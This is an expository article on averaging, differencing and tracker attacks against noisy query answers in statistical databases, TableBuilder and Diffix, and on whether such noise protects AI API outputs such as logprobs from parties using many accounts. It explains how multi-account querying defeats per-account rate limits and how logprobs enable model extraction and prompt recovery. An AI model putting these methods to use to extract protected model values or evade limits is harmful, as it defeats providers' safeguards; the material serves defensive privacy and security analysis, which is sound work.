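# Averaging and differencing attacks on noisy query answers, and whether noise in AI APIs holds against many accounts

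## Noisy answers, repeated questions and accounts

Output perturbation protects an exact quantity that a service has to use but wants to hide, such as a count, a token probability or a model's internal size. This quantity is called the protected value. The service computes the exact answer to a question, changes it at random and returns the changed version. Asghar and Kaafar (2019) describe a working example in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*. TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for counting census records, adds a small random error to each count. A company that sells access to an AI model could perturb the model's probabilities in the same way.

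Two attacks on noisy answers are much older than AI services. An averaging attack combines many noisy answers that share one true value, so that the noise cancels. A differencing attack subtracts the answers to two overlapping questions to isolate what differs between them. Both attacks need more than one answer, so a service can try to limit how many each customer gets, usually by account. But one party may hold many accounts, which makes it unclear how much the limit protects.

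### Refusing questions and adding noise

Computer scientists met the problem early in statistical databases, which release totals and averages about groups while keeping individual records private. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), imagined an electrical engineering department with one female professor. Anyone given the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can find hers by subtraction.

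The defences fall into two families. Restriction withholds answers, including harmless ones that would let a user work out a sensitive one. Perturbation adds noise to the data or the results, with the aim of answering more questions than restriction alone would allow.

Simple rules for restricting questions fail to protect individuals. Suppose a medical database refuses any question about a small group. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, gives two questions that would pass: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. If many people have the trait, both groups are large, and the difference between the answers shows whether Mr X has it. A stricter rule also refuses questions about groups that include nearly everyone, because subtracting the answer for such a group from the answer for the whole database exposes the few people outside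 it. Dwork's pair would normally pass that rule too, and Denning and Schlorer note that combinations of questions known as trackers easily defeat it.

A service can also keep a history of its past answers and refuse any question that would complete a disclosure. Dwork objects that this checking, called query auditing, is computationally infeasible, and that a refusal can itself reveal information. A cruder rule is to refuse any question about a group that shares more than a few records with an earlier one. Denning and Schlorer see no practical use for this rule, because statisticians routinely need totals for overlapping groups, such as everybody's pay and then the men's.

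Auditing also depends on whose history the service checks. If it checks each account's history separately, two accounts can together get answers to a pair of questions that it would refuse to a single account.

Denning and Schlorer wanted noisy statistics to have little or no bias, meaning that the errors should average out to about zero. This matters to users because errors that are all in the same direction mislead anyone who adds up a table, but averaging attacks rely on the same property. A known bias would not help the defender much, because anyone who knew it could subtract it.

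### Fresh noise and repeatable noise

How much a person gains by repeating a question depends on where the noise comes from. Fresh noise is noise that the service draws independently for each answer. Asghar and Kaafar describe a service that adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to every count. A single answer of 12 could mean a true count of 11, 12 or 13, but if someone repeats the question many times, the average of the answers approaches the true count. Dwork calls this "disastrous" because it makes differencing work again. Someone can average out the noise in each of two answers, then subtract one from the other as effectively as if both were exact.

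The natural fix is repeatable noise, which some papers call sticky noise. The question, the records behind it or the model's internal state determines the noise, so the same input always gets the same error. Denning and Schlorer already recommended always giving equivalent questions the same response, but equivalence is hard to detect. If a service only stores each question and replays its old answer, a user can get around this by rewording the question. Dwork points out that in a rich enough query language, no procedure can decide in general whether two questions mean the same thing.

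TableBuilder avoids the problem of wording. Its algorithm ties the noise to the set of people whom a question selects, so two questions that pick out the same people get the same error however the user phrases them. (Asghar and Kaafar got round this as well, using questions that select different people.)

Extra accounts help an attacker remove fresh noise, but not repeatable noise that is the same for every account. If a hundred accounts ask the same question, fresh noise gives their answers independent errors, which average out, while this repeatable noise gives every answer the same error.

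### What an AI service returns, and what it may want to hide

A customer's program uses a commercial AI model through an application programming interface (API), sending an input and getting an output back. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Logprobs are the logarithms of those probabilities.

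OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists the response text, optional log probabilities (logprobs) for each token and its top alternatives, a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each file a search finds, and the model's encrypted reasoning. Among other AI services, a classifier returns class scores, one number per label, such as how likely an email is to be spam. An embedding model returns a long list of numbers that places a text or image near others with a similar meaning.

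A provider may want to hide exact class scores because they help a rival with model extraction, which means learning a model's parameters or copying its behaviour through its query interface. It may also want to hide embeddings, which could reveal information about the model that made them or about private text that someone else submitted to it.

Logprobs have the clearest record of revealing hidden information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have used them to recover the prompt behind an answer. Researchers have also used them to find a model's hidden dimension (the length of the internal list of numbers from which it computes its logits) and the layer of parameters that computes the logits. Plain text seems to contain less that a provider would need to hide, but the provider may want to protect the model's private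 reasoning or secret instructions, and above all the behaviour that a competitor could imitate.

Providers differ in whether they release logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs when asked, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each step. Google announced logprobs for the Gemini API on its Vertex AI platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request logprobs only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not have. Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets programs written for OpenAI's interface run on Claude, ignores requests for logprobs, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page.

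In Denning and Schlorer's terms, all of this is restriction, and so is limiting the number of requests. For example, a user of the older Gemini 1.5 reported in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* that after three calls they got an error message about a daily maximum on requests with logprobs.

Deployed APIs can add randomness deliberately without changing the protected value. OpenAI's *Get a model response* documents "stream obfuscation", which adds random characters to a separate field of the messages that stream an answer. This padding evens out the size of the messages and leaves the answer exact.

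### Randomness that nobody added as a defence

A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives different answers. Most of this variation comes from sampling: the system computes a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likelier tokens, and at temperature zero the system always picks the likeliest.

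Sampling draws each token from the model's probabilities without changing them, which distinguishes it from output perturbation. At temperature one, a token with a probability of 0.3 appears in about 30 of every 100 draws, so a service that withholds the probability still reveals it gradually through the text.

Some variation remains at temperature zero. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mainly to changes in batch size, whereas a common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with the load and affects the order of the additions. The server would get the same results from the same batch, but a single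 customer cannot see the other requests in it.

Numerical differences between runs can change the text considerably. In the experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different completions. Once the engineers had made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 gave the same completion. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator controls sampling but does not remove these numerical differences.

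The differences in the probabilities themselves are mostly tiny. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times on four open models, using four types of processor and varying the other prompts in the batch. They recorded the highest and lowest probability of each of the ten most likely tokens. The gap was below 0.01% for about 90% of these tokens and reached 5% for roughly 1%. The larger gaps occurred for tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but softmax reduces this variation when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Each run used a single GPU, which Fu and colleagues expected to be the best case for repeatable results, so a large commercial service may well vary more.

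A provider probably can't rely on this accidental noise to hide exact values, and one that wants noise to protect something has to add much more of it deliberately. Chauvin and colleagues tracked GPT-4.1's logprobs for a one-letter prompt over two weeks and found that each value fluctuated around an average. They used such averages to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling its customers. In tests on open models, comparing the average logprobs from two sets of ten answers was enough to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. They estimated that hourly checks of this kind would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

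### Accounts and rate limits

A rate limit caps how much a customer may ask for in a given time. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A customer who exceeds any of them gets an error message with the time to wait. The allowance depends on a usage tier, and customers move up automatically as they use the service more. OpenAI applies whichever limit the customer reaches first, so 20 short requests use up an allowance of 20 requests per minute even if most of the token allowance is left.

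Both companies set their limits per organisation, not per person, and OpenAI also sets them per project within an organisation. Colleagues in one organisation therefore share an allowance, while two organisations have separate allowances even if the same person controls both. Below, "account" means whatever unit a provider's limit applies to.

A per-minute limit restricts how fast a customer can send requests, but not how many they can send in total. At 20 requests a minute, a customer can send 28,800 in a day. A privacy budget instead caps the total privacy loss over all answers. Once the cap is reached, the service must stop answering or add more noise.

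Multi-account querying means that one party spreads its questions over several accounts. When the accounts pose as separate users, security researchers call it a Sybil attack. Some cases are innocent, such as a company whose departments signed up separately, but malicious networks have also been documented. In either case, the party gets more answers than one account's limit allows, or the same number sooner, and any history the service keeps per account covers only part of what the party has learned.

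### What the outcome depends on

Whether noise keeps a value hidden depends on the size and type of the noise, how many useful answers one party can collect, and whether the service counts those answers per account or across all accounts.

Repeating a question gives the party another useful answer only if the service adds fresh noise each time. With repeatable noise, the party has to find different questions that bear on the same value, which may be easy or practically impossible depending on the service.

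Suppose a provider calculates that its noise hides a value from anyone with no more than 1,000 useful answers, and limits each account to 1,000 answers in total. The value is then protected from a party with one account. But a party with fifty accounts can collect 50,000 answers, and if each answer has fresh noise, the guarantee no longer holds. Applying the limit across all accounts would restore it, but every customer would then share the same 1,000 answers, which is far too few for a large commercial API. The provider can add more noise instead, but this makes the answers less accurate for all customers, including the great majority who had no interest in the protected value.

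This reasoning applies to someone estimating one fixed number, but much of what people take from AI services is different. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. These outputs have no single true value for noise to hide, so there is nothing to average. Each good answer is useful on its own, and a varied collection is probably more useful than answers to the same question asked a thousand times. Model extraction can involve estimation, such as finding a hidden dimension, or collecting outputs to copy a model's behaviour.

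When someone collects answers to copy a model, the number of answers they can gather matters more than the precision of any one of them, so defense depends mostly on rate limits and account controls. Noise can still help, but it has to alter the text itself, and paying customers then receive the altered text too.

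## How differencing and averaging recover a value

Suppose a company with 300 employees lets its managers ask how many staff fit a description. To protect individuals, the system refuses any question about fewer than 10 people or more than 290. A manager who wants to know whether the head of finance has asthma can still find out by asking two permitted questions.

| Question | Exact count | Noisy count |
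|---|---|---|
| How many employees have asthma? | 24 | 26 |
| How many employees other than the head of finance have asthma? | 23 | 22 |
| Difference | 1 | 4 |

The exact counts differ by one, so the head of finance has asthma. Equal counts would have shown the opposite. Both groups are large enough to pass the size rule.

Averages are open to the same attack. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, considered a system that reports the average of any group of exactly k records. Someone who knows one person's value asks for the average of that person and k − 1 others, then asks again with a stranger in the known person's place. The others' values cancel, and the change in the average gives the stranger's value.

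Dobkin and colleagues also proved a limit on such attacks. If each question covers k records, no two questions share more than r records, and the user knows no values in advance, isolating one value takes at least 1 + (k − 1)/r questions. With groups of 100 that share at most 10 records, the minimum is 11 questions. A cap of 10 questions would therefore make the database safe, but Denning and Schlorer's objection that overlap limits rule out ordinary statistics still applies.

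The cap works only if it applies to the combined questions of everyone who pools answers. If each of two users may ask 10 questions, they can ask 20 between them, and the proof no longer guarantees that the database is protected. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues analyse only a single questioner because one questioner can represent any number of colluding users.

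### Trackers

A minimum group size fails because a user can pad a small group with other people until it is large enough, then subtract the padding. The description that supplies the padding is called a tracker. Jan Schlorer described the first kind, and *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that the method works on almost any database that gives exact answers.

One example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database does not give the total salary for that group. But it does give the total salary for all five women, $90,000, and for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

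This is an individual tracker. It depends on knowing a description that fits Dodd alone, and the user needs a new one for each target. A general tracker works for every target. If the database has n records and refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, then any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. To find the total for a small forbidden group C, the user combines four answers:

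total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)

The first two groups together include everyone once and the members of C a second time. Subtracting the last two groups removes everyone once, which leaves C. In the college, T can be the seven men. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000, and the women, who already include Dodd, earn $90,000. Subtracting $104,000 for the men and $90,000 for the women from the sum of these leaves $15,000 again. The last two answers are the same for every target, so the user needs them only once. After that, each new target takes at most four more questions.

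A stricter size rule delays the attack but does not reliably stop it. A general tracker can exist only when k is no more than a quarter of n. For larger k, Denning and colleagues describe a double tracker, a pair of overlapping groups that works until k reaches a third of n and needs at most seven questions. At that point, the database answers only questions about groups in the middle third of possible sizes. They concluded that limits this severe could make a database useless for statistics without securing it.

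Trackers also seem easy to find. A general tracker must exist if n is at least 4k and the database contains at least 2k + 1 distinguishable types of people. Real databases tend to be varied enough. In one medical database, Schlorer found that ten characteristics distinguished 98% of the records. Schlorer also calculated that if the values of each characteristic are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases.

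### What noise does to a difference

Trackers work this cleanly only if the answers are exact. Suppose the company's system adds a whole number from −3 to 3 to each count, with all seven equally likely. The usual measure of such noise is its variance, the average of the squared errors, which here is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/7 = 4. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is 2, which is the typical size of an error.

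The variances of independent errors add, even when the user subtracts one answer from the other. The difference between two noisy counts therefore has a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it is less precise than either count. The general tracker combines four answers, which raises the variance to 16 and the standard deviation to 4, while the user is trying to tell 0 from 1.

In the table above, the noisy counts of 26 and 22 differ by 4. A difference of 4 has a probability of 4/49 if the head of finance has asthma and 3/49 if not, so seeing it raises the manager's odds that the head of finance has asthma by a factor of only 4/3.

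### Early defences against trackers

*Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) proposes denying users exact control over which records an answer covers. For each query, the system finds the matching records, keeps each one with probability p, and computes the answer from those it kept. With p = 0.9375, it leaves out one matching record in 16 on average. A user who queries a group with and without a target and subtracts the answers no longer knows whether the target was sampled, or whether both samples included the same other people.

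Honest users who ask about large groups still get accurate counts. At p = 0.9375, the typical error is below 1% for groups of more than 667 records. The relative error is much larger for attackers, because they try to isolate one record by subtracting counts of large groups. Denning tried 50 random tracker attacks on simulated databases, each aimed at a single person, so that the correct count was 1. The estimated count was wrong by an average of 222% in a database of 100 records, 448% in one of 500 and 759% in one of 1,000. The error grew with database size because the tracker covered about half the database, and larger groups have a larger absolute sampling error.

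The method is weak for very small groups, where a high p means the sample usually includes the whole group. Under one assumption about how often users ask about groups of each size, Denning calculated that when p is above 0.9, a reported count of one is correct at least 90% of the time. Denning therefore suggested keeping a minimum group size as well. *Microdata disclosure limitation in statistical databases* (1991) supports this, finding that neither random sampling nor a size limit gave adequate security alone, but that together they significantly reduced the risk of disclosure.

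Adding noise to answers also seems to work better alongside query restriction. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* (2000) applied the combination to 1990 census data from Ohio and derived the conditions under which it deters a tracker attack better than either defence alone. This makes sense because a size limit forces the attacker to combine several answers, each with its own noise.

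But all these results concern an attacker who uses each answer once. Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change the distribution of answers, and it is most often achieved by adding Laplace noise. Sarathy and Muralidhar (2011) studied this noise in *Evaluating Laplace Noise Addition to Satisfy Differential Privacy for Numeric Data*. They found that a tracker attack might succeed against it, and that preventing the attack might require the variance of the noise to grow with the number of questions. Noise of fixed variance gives less protection as answers accumulate.

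### Averaging independent answers

Let v be the true value and let the service return v + e₁, v + e₂ and so on, where the errors are independent, average zero and each have variance σ². The mean of n answers is

v + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

Because the errors are independent, their sum has variance nσ². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the mean is σ²/n and its standard deviation is σ/√n. The user needs four times as many answers to halve the error.

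The noise between −3 and 3 in the earlier example has σ = 2. The manager wants a mean within 0.5 of the true count, because rounding it to the nearest whole number then gives the exact count. With a few dozen answers, the error in the mean is approximately normally distributed, so it is within 1.96 standard deviations of zero about 95% of the time. The manager therefore needs 1.96 × 2/√n to be at most 0.5, which gives n ≥ 61.5, or 62 answers.

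If the system allowed 10 answers per account (an invented limit), collecting 62 answers would take 7 accounts. With only one account, the mean of the 10 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.63, and rounding it would give the right count somewhat more than half the time.

With more noise, an attacker needs more accounts. Noise between −6 and 6 has a variance of 14, so the attacker needs 216 answers, or 22 accounts. Differencing also takes more answers than finding a single count. Under the original noise, the manager needs 123 answers to each question to estimate the difference between two counts to within 0.5, for a total of 246 answers, or 25 accounts.

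These figures assume the attacker uses the mean, which is not always the most efficient method. Denning notes that comparing several answers can narrow the range that contains a confidential value. If the noise never exceeds 3 in either direction, answers of 21 and 27 together prove that the count is 24. The chance of seeing both extremes passes 95% after 24 answers, which takes only 3 accounts. Noise without a fixed maximum prevents this attack, but averaging still works on it.

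Random sample queries are open to averaging too. Denning's system always returned the same answer to the same formula, but someone could write equivalent formulas that produced different samples. Denning estimated how many of these answers someone would have to average to find an exact count, using the same standard of accuracy, a 95% interval one record wide.

| Records in the group | Probability of keeping each record | Answers needed |
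|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | over 450 |
| 100 | 0.5 | over 1,500 |
| 100 | 0.9375 | about 100 |
| 10 | 0.9375 | about 10 |

The number of answers needed rises in proportion to the size of the group, because sampling a larger group adds more variance to the count. Finding an individual's value from averages takes far more. In a database of 20,000 people, with a tracker covering about half of them, Denning put the figure at over 85,300 answers for p = 0.9375 and over 1.28 million for p = 0.5. Denning thought this would stop someone working by hand, but not necessarily someone using a computer to generate the questions.

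If the matching records determined the sample, as they determine TableBuilder's noise, rewording a query would be useless. But a user could still split the group in different ways, such as into women under 20 and women of 20 or over, and add up the answers for the parts. Each split gives a new estimate of the same total. Denning suggested monitoring users for such systematic questioning, but monitoring works only if the system can connect the questions to one party.

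### When the errors are correlated

The formula σ/√n holds only for independent errors. Suppose instead that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, a number that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of their sum then includes a contribution of ρσ² from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the mean becomes

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

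As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first, ρσ². If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below this value, however many answers the attacker collects.

A service can produce such errors by adding noise in two parts. It draws one part once for each question and reuses it, and draws the other part anew for every answer. Averaging removes the fresh part and leaves the reused part, which has variance ρσ².

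Averaging any number of answers with correlation ρ is no more accurate than averaging 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, even a thousand accounts can't give the manager a better estimate than 10 independent answers would. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the manager needs 158 answers to get within 0.5 of the count with 95% probability, compared with 62 if the answers were independent, and at ρ = 0.02 no number of answers is enough.

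This protection depends on sharing the reused part across accounts. Suppose the service draws it separately for each account, so that errors have a correlation of 0.1 within an account and none between accounts. The mean of ten answers from one account then has a variance of 0.76, and averaging the means from 12 accounts reaches the target. The manager needs 12 accounts instead of 7, but the variance no longer has a floor. Even if each account always gets the same error, so that repeating a question within it is useless, averaging one answer from each of 62 accounts reaches the target because errors in different accounts are independent.

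Correlation between errors makes averaging less effective but differencing more effective. If two answers have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the errors nearly cancel when ρ is close to 1. *Disclosure limitation using autocorrelated noise* (1993) describes both extremes as bad, because independent errors leave a database very exposed to repeated questions, while completely dependent errors increase the risk from trackers.

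Differencing can cancel noise that is attached to individual records. Traub, Yemini and Wozniakowski (1981), in *Statistical Security of a Statistical Data Base*, proposed giving every record a fixed random error and computing all answers from the altered records. In their example, the average salary is $20,000 and each salary has an error with a standard deviation of $4,000. The total for 100 people then has a typical error of $40,000. But subtracting the total for 99 of them cancels those 99 errors and leaves one person's salary with a typical error of $4,000. If each total had instead carried independent noise of $40,000, the typical error would have been about $57,000.

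Repeating the subtraction gives the same altered salary every time, so the record is still protected, but the protection is much weaker than the noise in the totals suggests. Traub and colleagues therefore wanted the error on each record to be large enough on its own to hide that record, and relied on large groups to keep averages accurate.

They also considered a refinement for users who dislike occasional large errors. If the fixed noise pushed an answer beyond a promised bound, the system would instead return the exact answer plus newly drawn noise that stayed within the bound. Averaging would then work again, since someone could combine answers for groups that triggered the correction to estimate a single record. In the case they analysed, the number of questions needed to find one such group by trial grew exponentially with the size of the database.

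Other designs fall between fixed and independent noise. *Disclosure limitation using autocorrelated noise* proposes autoregressive noise, in which each error is part of the previous one plus a new random amount. The variance of the mean falls much more slowly than with independent errors. If each error carries over 90% of the one before, for example, an attacker needs about 19 times as many answers for the same precision. The answers also move above and below the true value often enough that users don't all agree on the same wrong number, as they can with fixed noise. Averaging still works with enough answers, because errors far apart in the sequence are almost independent.

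Leland Beck proposed a layered version in 1980, which Adam and Wortmann compare with random sample queries in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*. The system adds several noise terms to each count, redrawing the first for every answer, the second after every d answers, the third after every d² and so on. With j layers, an attacker needs about dʲ answers to reduce the variance to a level the administrator considers unsafe, compared with about j × d for independent noise of the same total variance. For d = 3, which Adam and Wortmann give as the best value, four layers raise the number from 12 to 81, and ten layers raise it from 30 to 59,049.

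This trade-off strongly favors the defender, because the noise in each answer grows only in proportion to the number of layers. But Traub and colleagues pointed out that Beck had proved the protection only for restricted forms of attack. Also, if a service ran a separate schedule for each account, the slow layers would differ between accounts, so someone with enough accounts could average them out too.

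### Bias and rounding

Averaging finds the value around which the answers are centred, which may not be the true value v. If the noise has a constant bias b, the mean approaches v + b. An attacker who does not know b can still cancel it by differencing two answers that it affects equally.

A bias that varies with the true value may not hide it either. Suppose the company's system replaces negative counts with zero, because a reported count of −2 looks absurd. With noise between −3 and 3, a true count of 0 gives an average answer of 0.86, a count of 1 gives 1.43 and a count of 2 gives 2.14. Each average is too high, but each is different, so someone who knows the rule can work backwards from the average to the count.

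Bias may hurt honest users more than attackers. Adam and Wortmann discuss databases that alter stored records and then use the altered values to decide who belongs in a group. If the noise in such a value varies as much as the value itself, an estimate based on it can be wrong by 50%. Output perturbation largely avoids this bias because it selects the group using the true records.

The effect of rounding depends on whether the system adds fresh noise first. A system that rounds exact counts to the nearest multiple of 5 reports 12 as 10 every time, so averaging repeated answers reveals nothing more. If the system adds fresh noise between −3 and 3 before rounding, a count of 12 sometimes comes out as 10 and sometimes as 15, and the average is 12.14. Counts of 11 and 13 give averages of 11.43 and 12.86. The attacker can still tell these counts apart, but may need more answers because the averages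 are closer together than the counts.

Random rounding is itself a source of noise. In the version that Adam and Wortmann describe, a count of 12 is rounded up to 15 with probability 2/5 and down to 10 with probability 3/5. The answers are therefore unbiased, but if the system draws again each time a query is repeated, their average approaches 12. Denning and Schlorer recommend letting the query determine the direction, so that repeating it gives the same answer and averaging doesn't help.

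Differencing can work even against rounding that never changes. Denning mentions attacks that add dummy records to a database. If a group's count, rounded to the nearest 5, is 10 and adding one known record changes it to 15, the group must have had 12 members, because 12 rounds down and 13 rounds up. This attack requires permission to add records, but if the query language allows it, an attacker could instead pad the group with people already in the database.

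### When the true value changes

Trackers and averaging both assume that the data stays the same between queries. Denning, Denning and Schwartz ruled out updates during an attack. In a live database people join and leave, so an attacker can also difference two answers to the same question. For example, someone can ask for a department's total salary before and after one person joins, then subtract the first answer from the second.

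Researchers disagreed about how much changes to a database matter. Denning and Schlorer thought administrators could probably ignore them if users who requested statistics could not also update the records, and noted that noise makes small changes harder to see. Adam and Wortmann were more concerned because frequent new versions of a database let users exploit the differences between them in ways that are hard to foresee. Their concern seems justified when outsiders know about the changes. For example, a colleague who knows when someone joined could compare answers from before and after that date without having permission to edit the database.

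Averaging is less accurate when the true value changes while the answers are being collected. Suppose the company's system allows each account 10 answers a day, and the hidden count rises by one every day. A manager with one account needs a week to collect the 62 answers from the earlier example. The mean of those answers is close to the count in the middle of the week, which is three below the current count. Collecting answers for longer would reduce the noise but make the mean more out of date.

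The manager could fit a straight line to the answers and read off its value at the end. This needs about four times as many answers for the same precision, which would take 25 days with one account, and it works only if the count rises steadily. With seven accounts, the manager could collect all 62 answers on the first day, before the count changed.

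## Noise that stays the same when a question is repeated

A service can make its noise repeatable without storing past answers by feeding the question, or the records behind it, into a pseudorandom number generator along with a secret key. The output looks random to anyone without the key, but the same input always produces the same number. If the company in the earlier examples used such a generator, a thousand accounts asking how many employees have asthma would all get 26, two more than the true count.

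This works only if every account's noise comes from the same key. Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022), in *QuerySnout*, point out that a system can accidentally lose this property through a faulty cache or by running several copies with different keys. Someone who reached ten such copies would get ten independent errors for the same question. Giving each account its own key has the same effect.

Even with a single key, a user can get new errors for the same total by splitting a group in different ways and adding up the counts for the parts. Researchers have tested how well this works against the algorithms behind two deployed systems, TableBuilder and Diffix.

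### TableBuilder

TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' census tool, adds bounded noise to its counts, so the error never exceeds a fixed number r in either direction. It also suppresses small counts. In the version that Asghar and Kaafar tested, r was 2 and the algorithm withheld any count of 4 or less. They treated each suppressed answer as a zero, which made their task harder because a zero could then mean either nobody or a few people.

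The algorithm ties the noise to the contributors, the people a question selects. It gives each person in the data a unique key, combines the contributors' keys, and uses the result to pick an error from a fixed table. If two groups of contributors differ by even one person, the algorithm picks a new error, and Asghar and Kaafar's attack exploits this.

Suppose a suburb has 900 residents in four age bands, A to D. A user can divide the bands into two groups in several ways, but the two true counts always add up to 900. The noisy counts below are invented, with errors of at most 2.

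| Split | First count | Second count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B, C and D | 241 | 658 | 899 |
| A and B / C and D | 552 | 350 | 902 |
| A and C / B and D | 441 | 460 | 901 |
| B / A, C and D | 308 | 591 | 899 |

The sums average 900.25, which rounds to the true total. Each of the eight counts covers a different set of people and so has its own error, which means averaging reduces the error as it would with fresh noise. With m occupied categories, there are 2^(m−1) − 1 ways to split them into two groups, or 7 for four bands and 2,047 for twelve.

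If all errors from −2 to 2 are equally likely, each count has a variance of 2 and each sum has a variance of 4. By the averaging formula, the mean of 50 sums has a standard deviation of 0.28 and rounds to the right total about 92% of the time. The mean of 200 sums does so 99.96% of the time.

A user can find the count for a single category by subtracting a total that leaves it out from one that includes it. This is ordinary differencing, except that averaging has already removed the noise from both totals. Suppression does not prevent this, because the user only asks about large groups.

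Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on 600,000 artificial records rather than the live census tool, because the real data are highly sensitive. They queried the records through an interface built on the same algorithm. One column had 107 possible values, and they tried to find the exact count for each. With 50 splits per value they report 104 exact counts (although their breakdown by size adds up to 103), and with 200 splits they recovered all 107. Six of the true counts were between 1 and 4, so the algorithm had suppressed them, but the attack recovered all six even with 50 splits. Small counts matter most for privacy. If a suburb has one man in his thirties, anyone who knows him can pick out his record and look up his other answers.

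They also tested larger errors on real data, using the ages in the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census. The table gives the share of 111 age counts that the attack recovered exactly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Largest error | 50 splits | 100 splits | 200 splits | 250 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

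Each split takes two questions, so 250 splits take 500 questions per age. Raising the largest error from 2 to 5 therefore meant the attack needed more questions, but did not stop it. Keeping r secret would not have helped much either. The number of men plus the number of women minus the number of people should be zero, so any other result is pure noise, and the extreme results show how large the errors can be. Asghar and Kaafar calculated that 200 small tables of this kind would reveal an r of 5 with more than 95% probability. They recommend publishing r, since honest analysts need to know how far off a count may be.

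Asghar and Kaafar report that the Bureau acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder and described some changes it was planning. It would limit how many queries each user could make, and users who reached the limit would have to reapply. Guests, who can use the tool without registering, would get only highly aggregated data. The Bureau would also monitor the usage logs.

### When the noise itself gives something away

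Noise tied to contributors has a second weakness, which does not depend on averaging. Suppose the company adopts TableBuilder's kind of noise, with errors from −2 to 2. The manager again asks how many employees have asthma and how many other than the head of finance have it. If the head of finance does not have asthma, both questions count the same people, so the answers are identical. If the head of finance has it, the groups differ and each answer gets its own error.

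Two different answers therefore prove that the head of finance has asthma. Equal answers are strong evidence against it, because if the head of finance had asthma, the two answers would have separate errors and would match only 4 times in 25. Even this less informative outcome changes the odds by a factor of more than 6, compared with only 4/3 for the pair of answers in the earlier example with fresh noise.

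Yosef Rinott and colleagues had described this attack in theory, and Creţu and colleagues tried it on a simplified copy of TableBuilder's algorithm. They hid a value that was equally likely to be yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 76% of the time on the Adult data and 78% on another set of US census records, but only 57% on a smaller insurance dataset, probably because the algorithm suppressed more answers.

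To exploit this leak, the attacker must know enough about the target to write two questions whose groups can differ only by whether they include the target. Averaging over complementary groups doesn't require that knowledge, but it takes far more questions. The leak became the main problem for Diffix.

### Diffix

Diffix is a commercial system that Aircloak developed with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It sits between an analyst and a database, takes questions in SQL, and returns noisy answers. Its developers presented it as an alternative to differential privacy that added less noise and allowed unlimited questions, and said it met the European Union's standard for anonymous data.

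Diffix's developers designed its noise partly to prevent users from averaging over complementary groups. A question to Diffix is a list of conditions, such as male, aged 37 and living in a particular postcode. Each condition adds two errors to the count, both drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The first, static noise, depends only on the condition's text, so "gender = male" adds the same static error to every question that contains it. The second, dynamic noise, depends on both the text and the set of people selected by the whole question. A question with three conditions has six errors, for a total variance of 6. Diffix then rounds the answer and suppresses counts below a threshold that averages 4 and varies from group to group.

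Static noise stops the attack on TableBuilder. Suppose someone wants the number of men, so they split the men into two age groups in many different ways, add the two counts each time, and average the sums. Every count contains the same static error for "gender = male", so every sum contains it twice. Averaging removes the other errors but not this one. These correlated errors keep the variance of the average above a minimum, and the result is typically off by about 2 however many splits the user tries.

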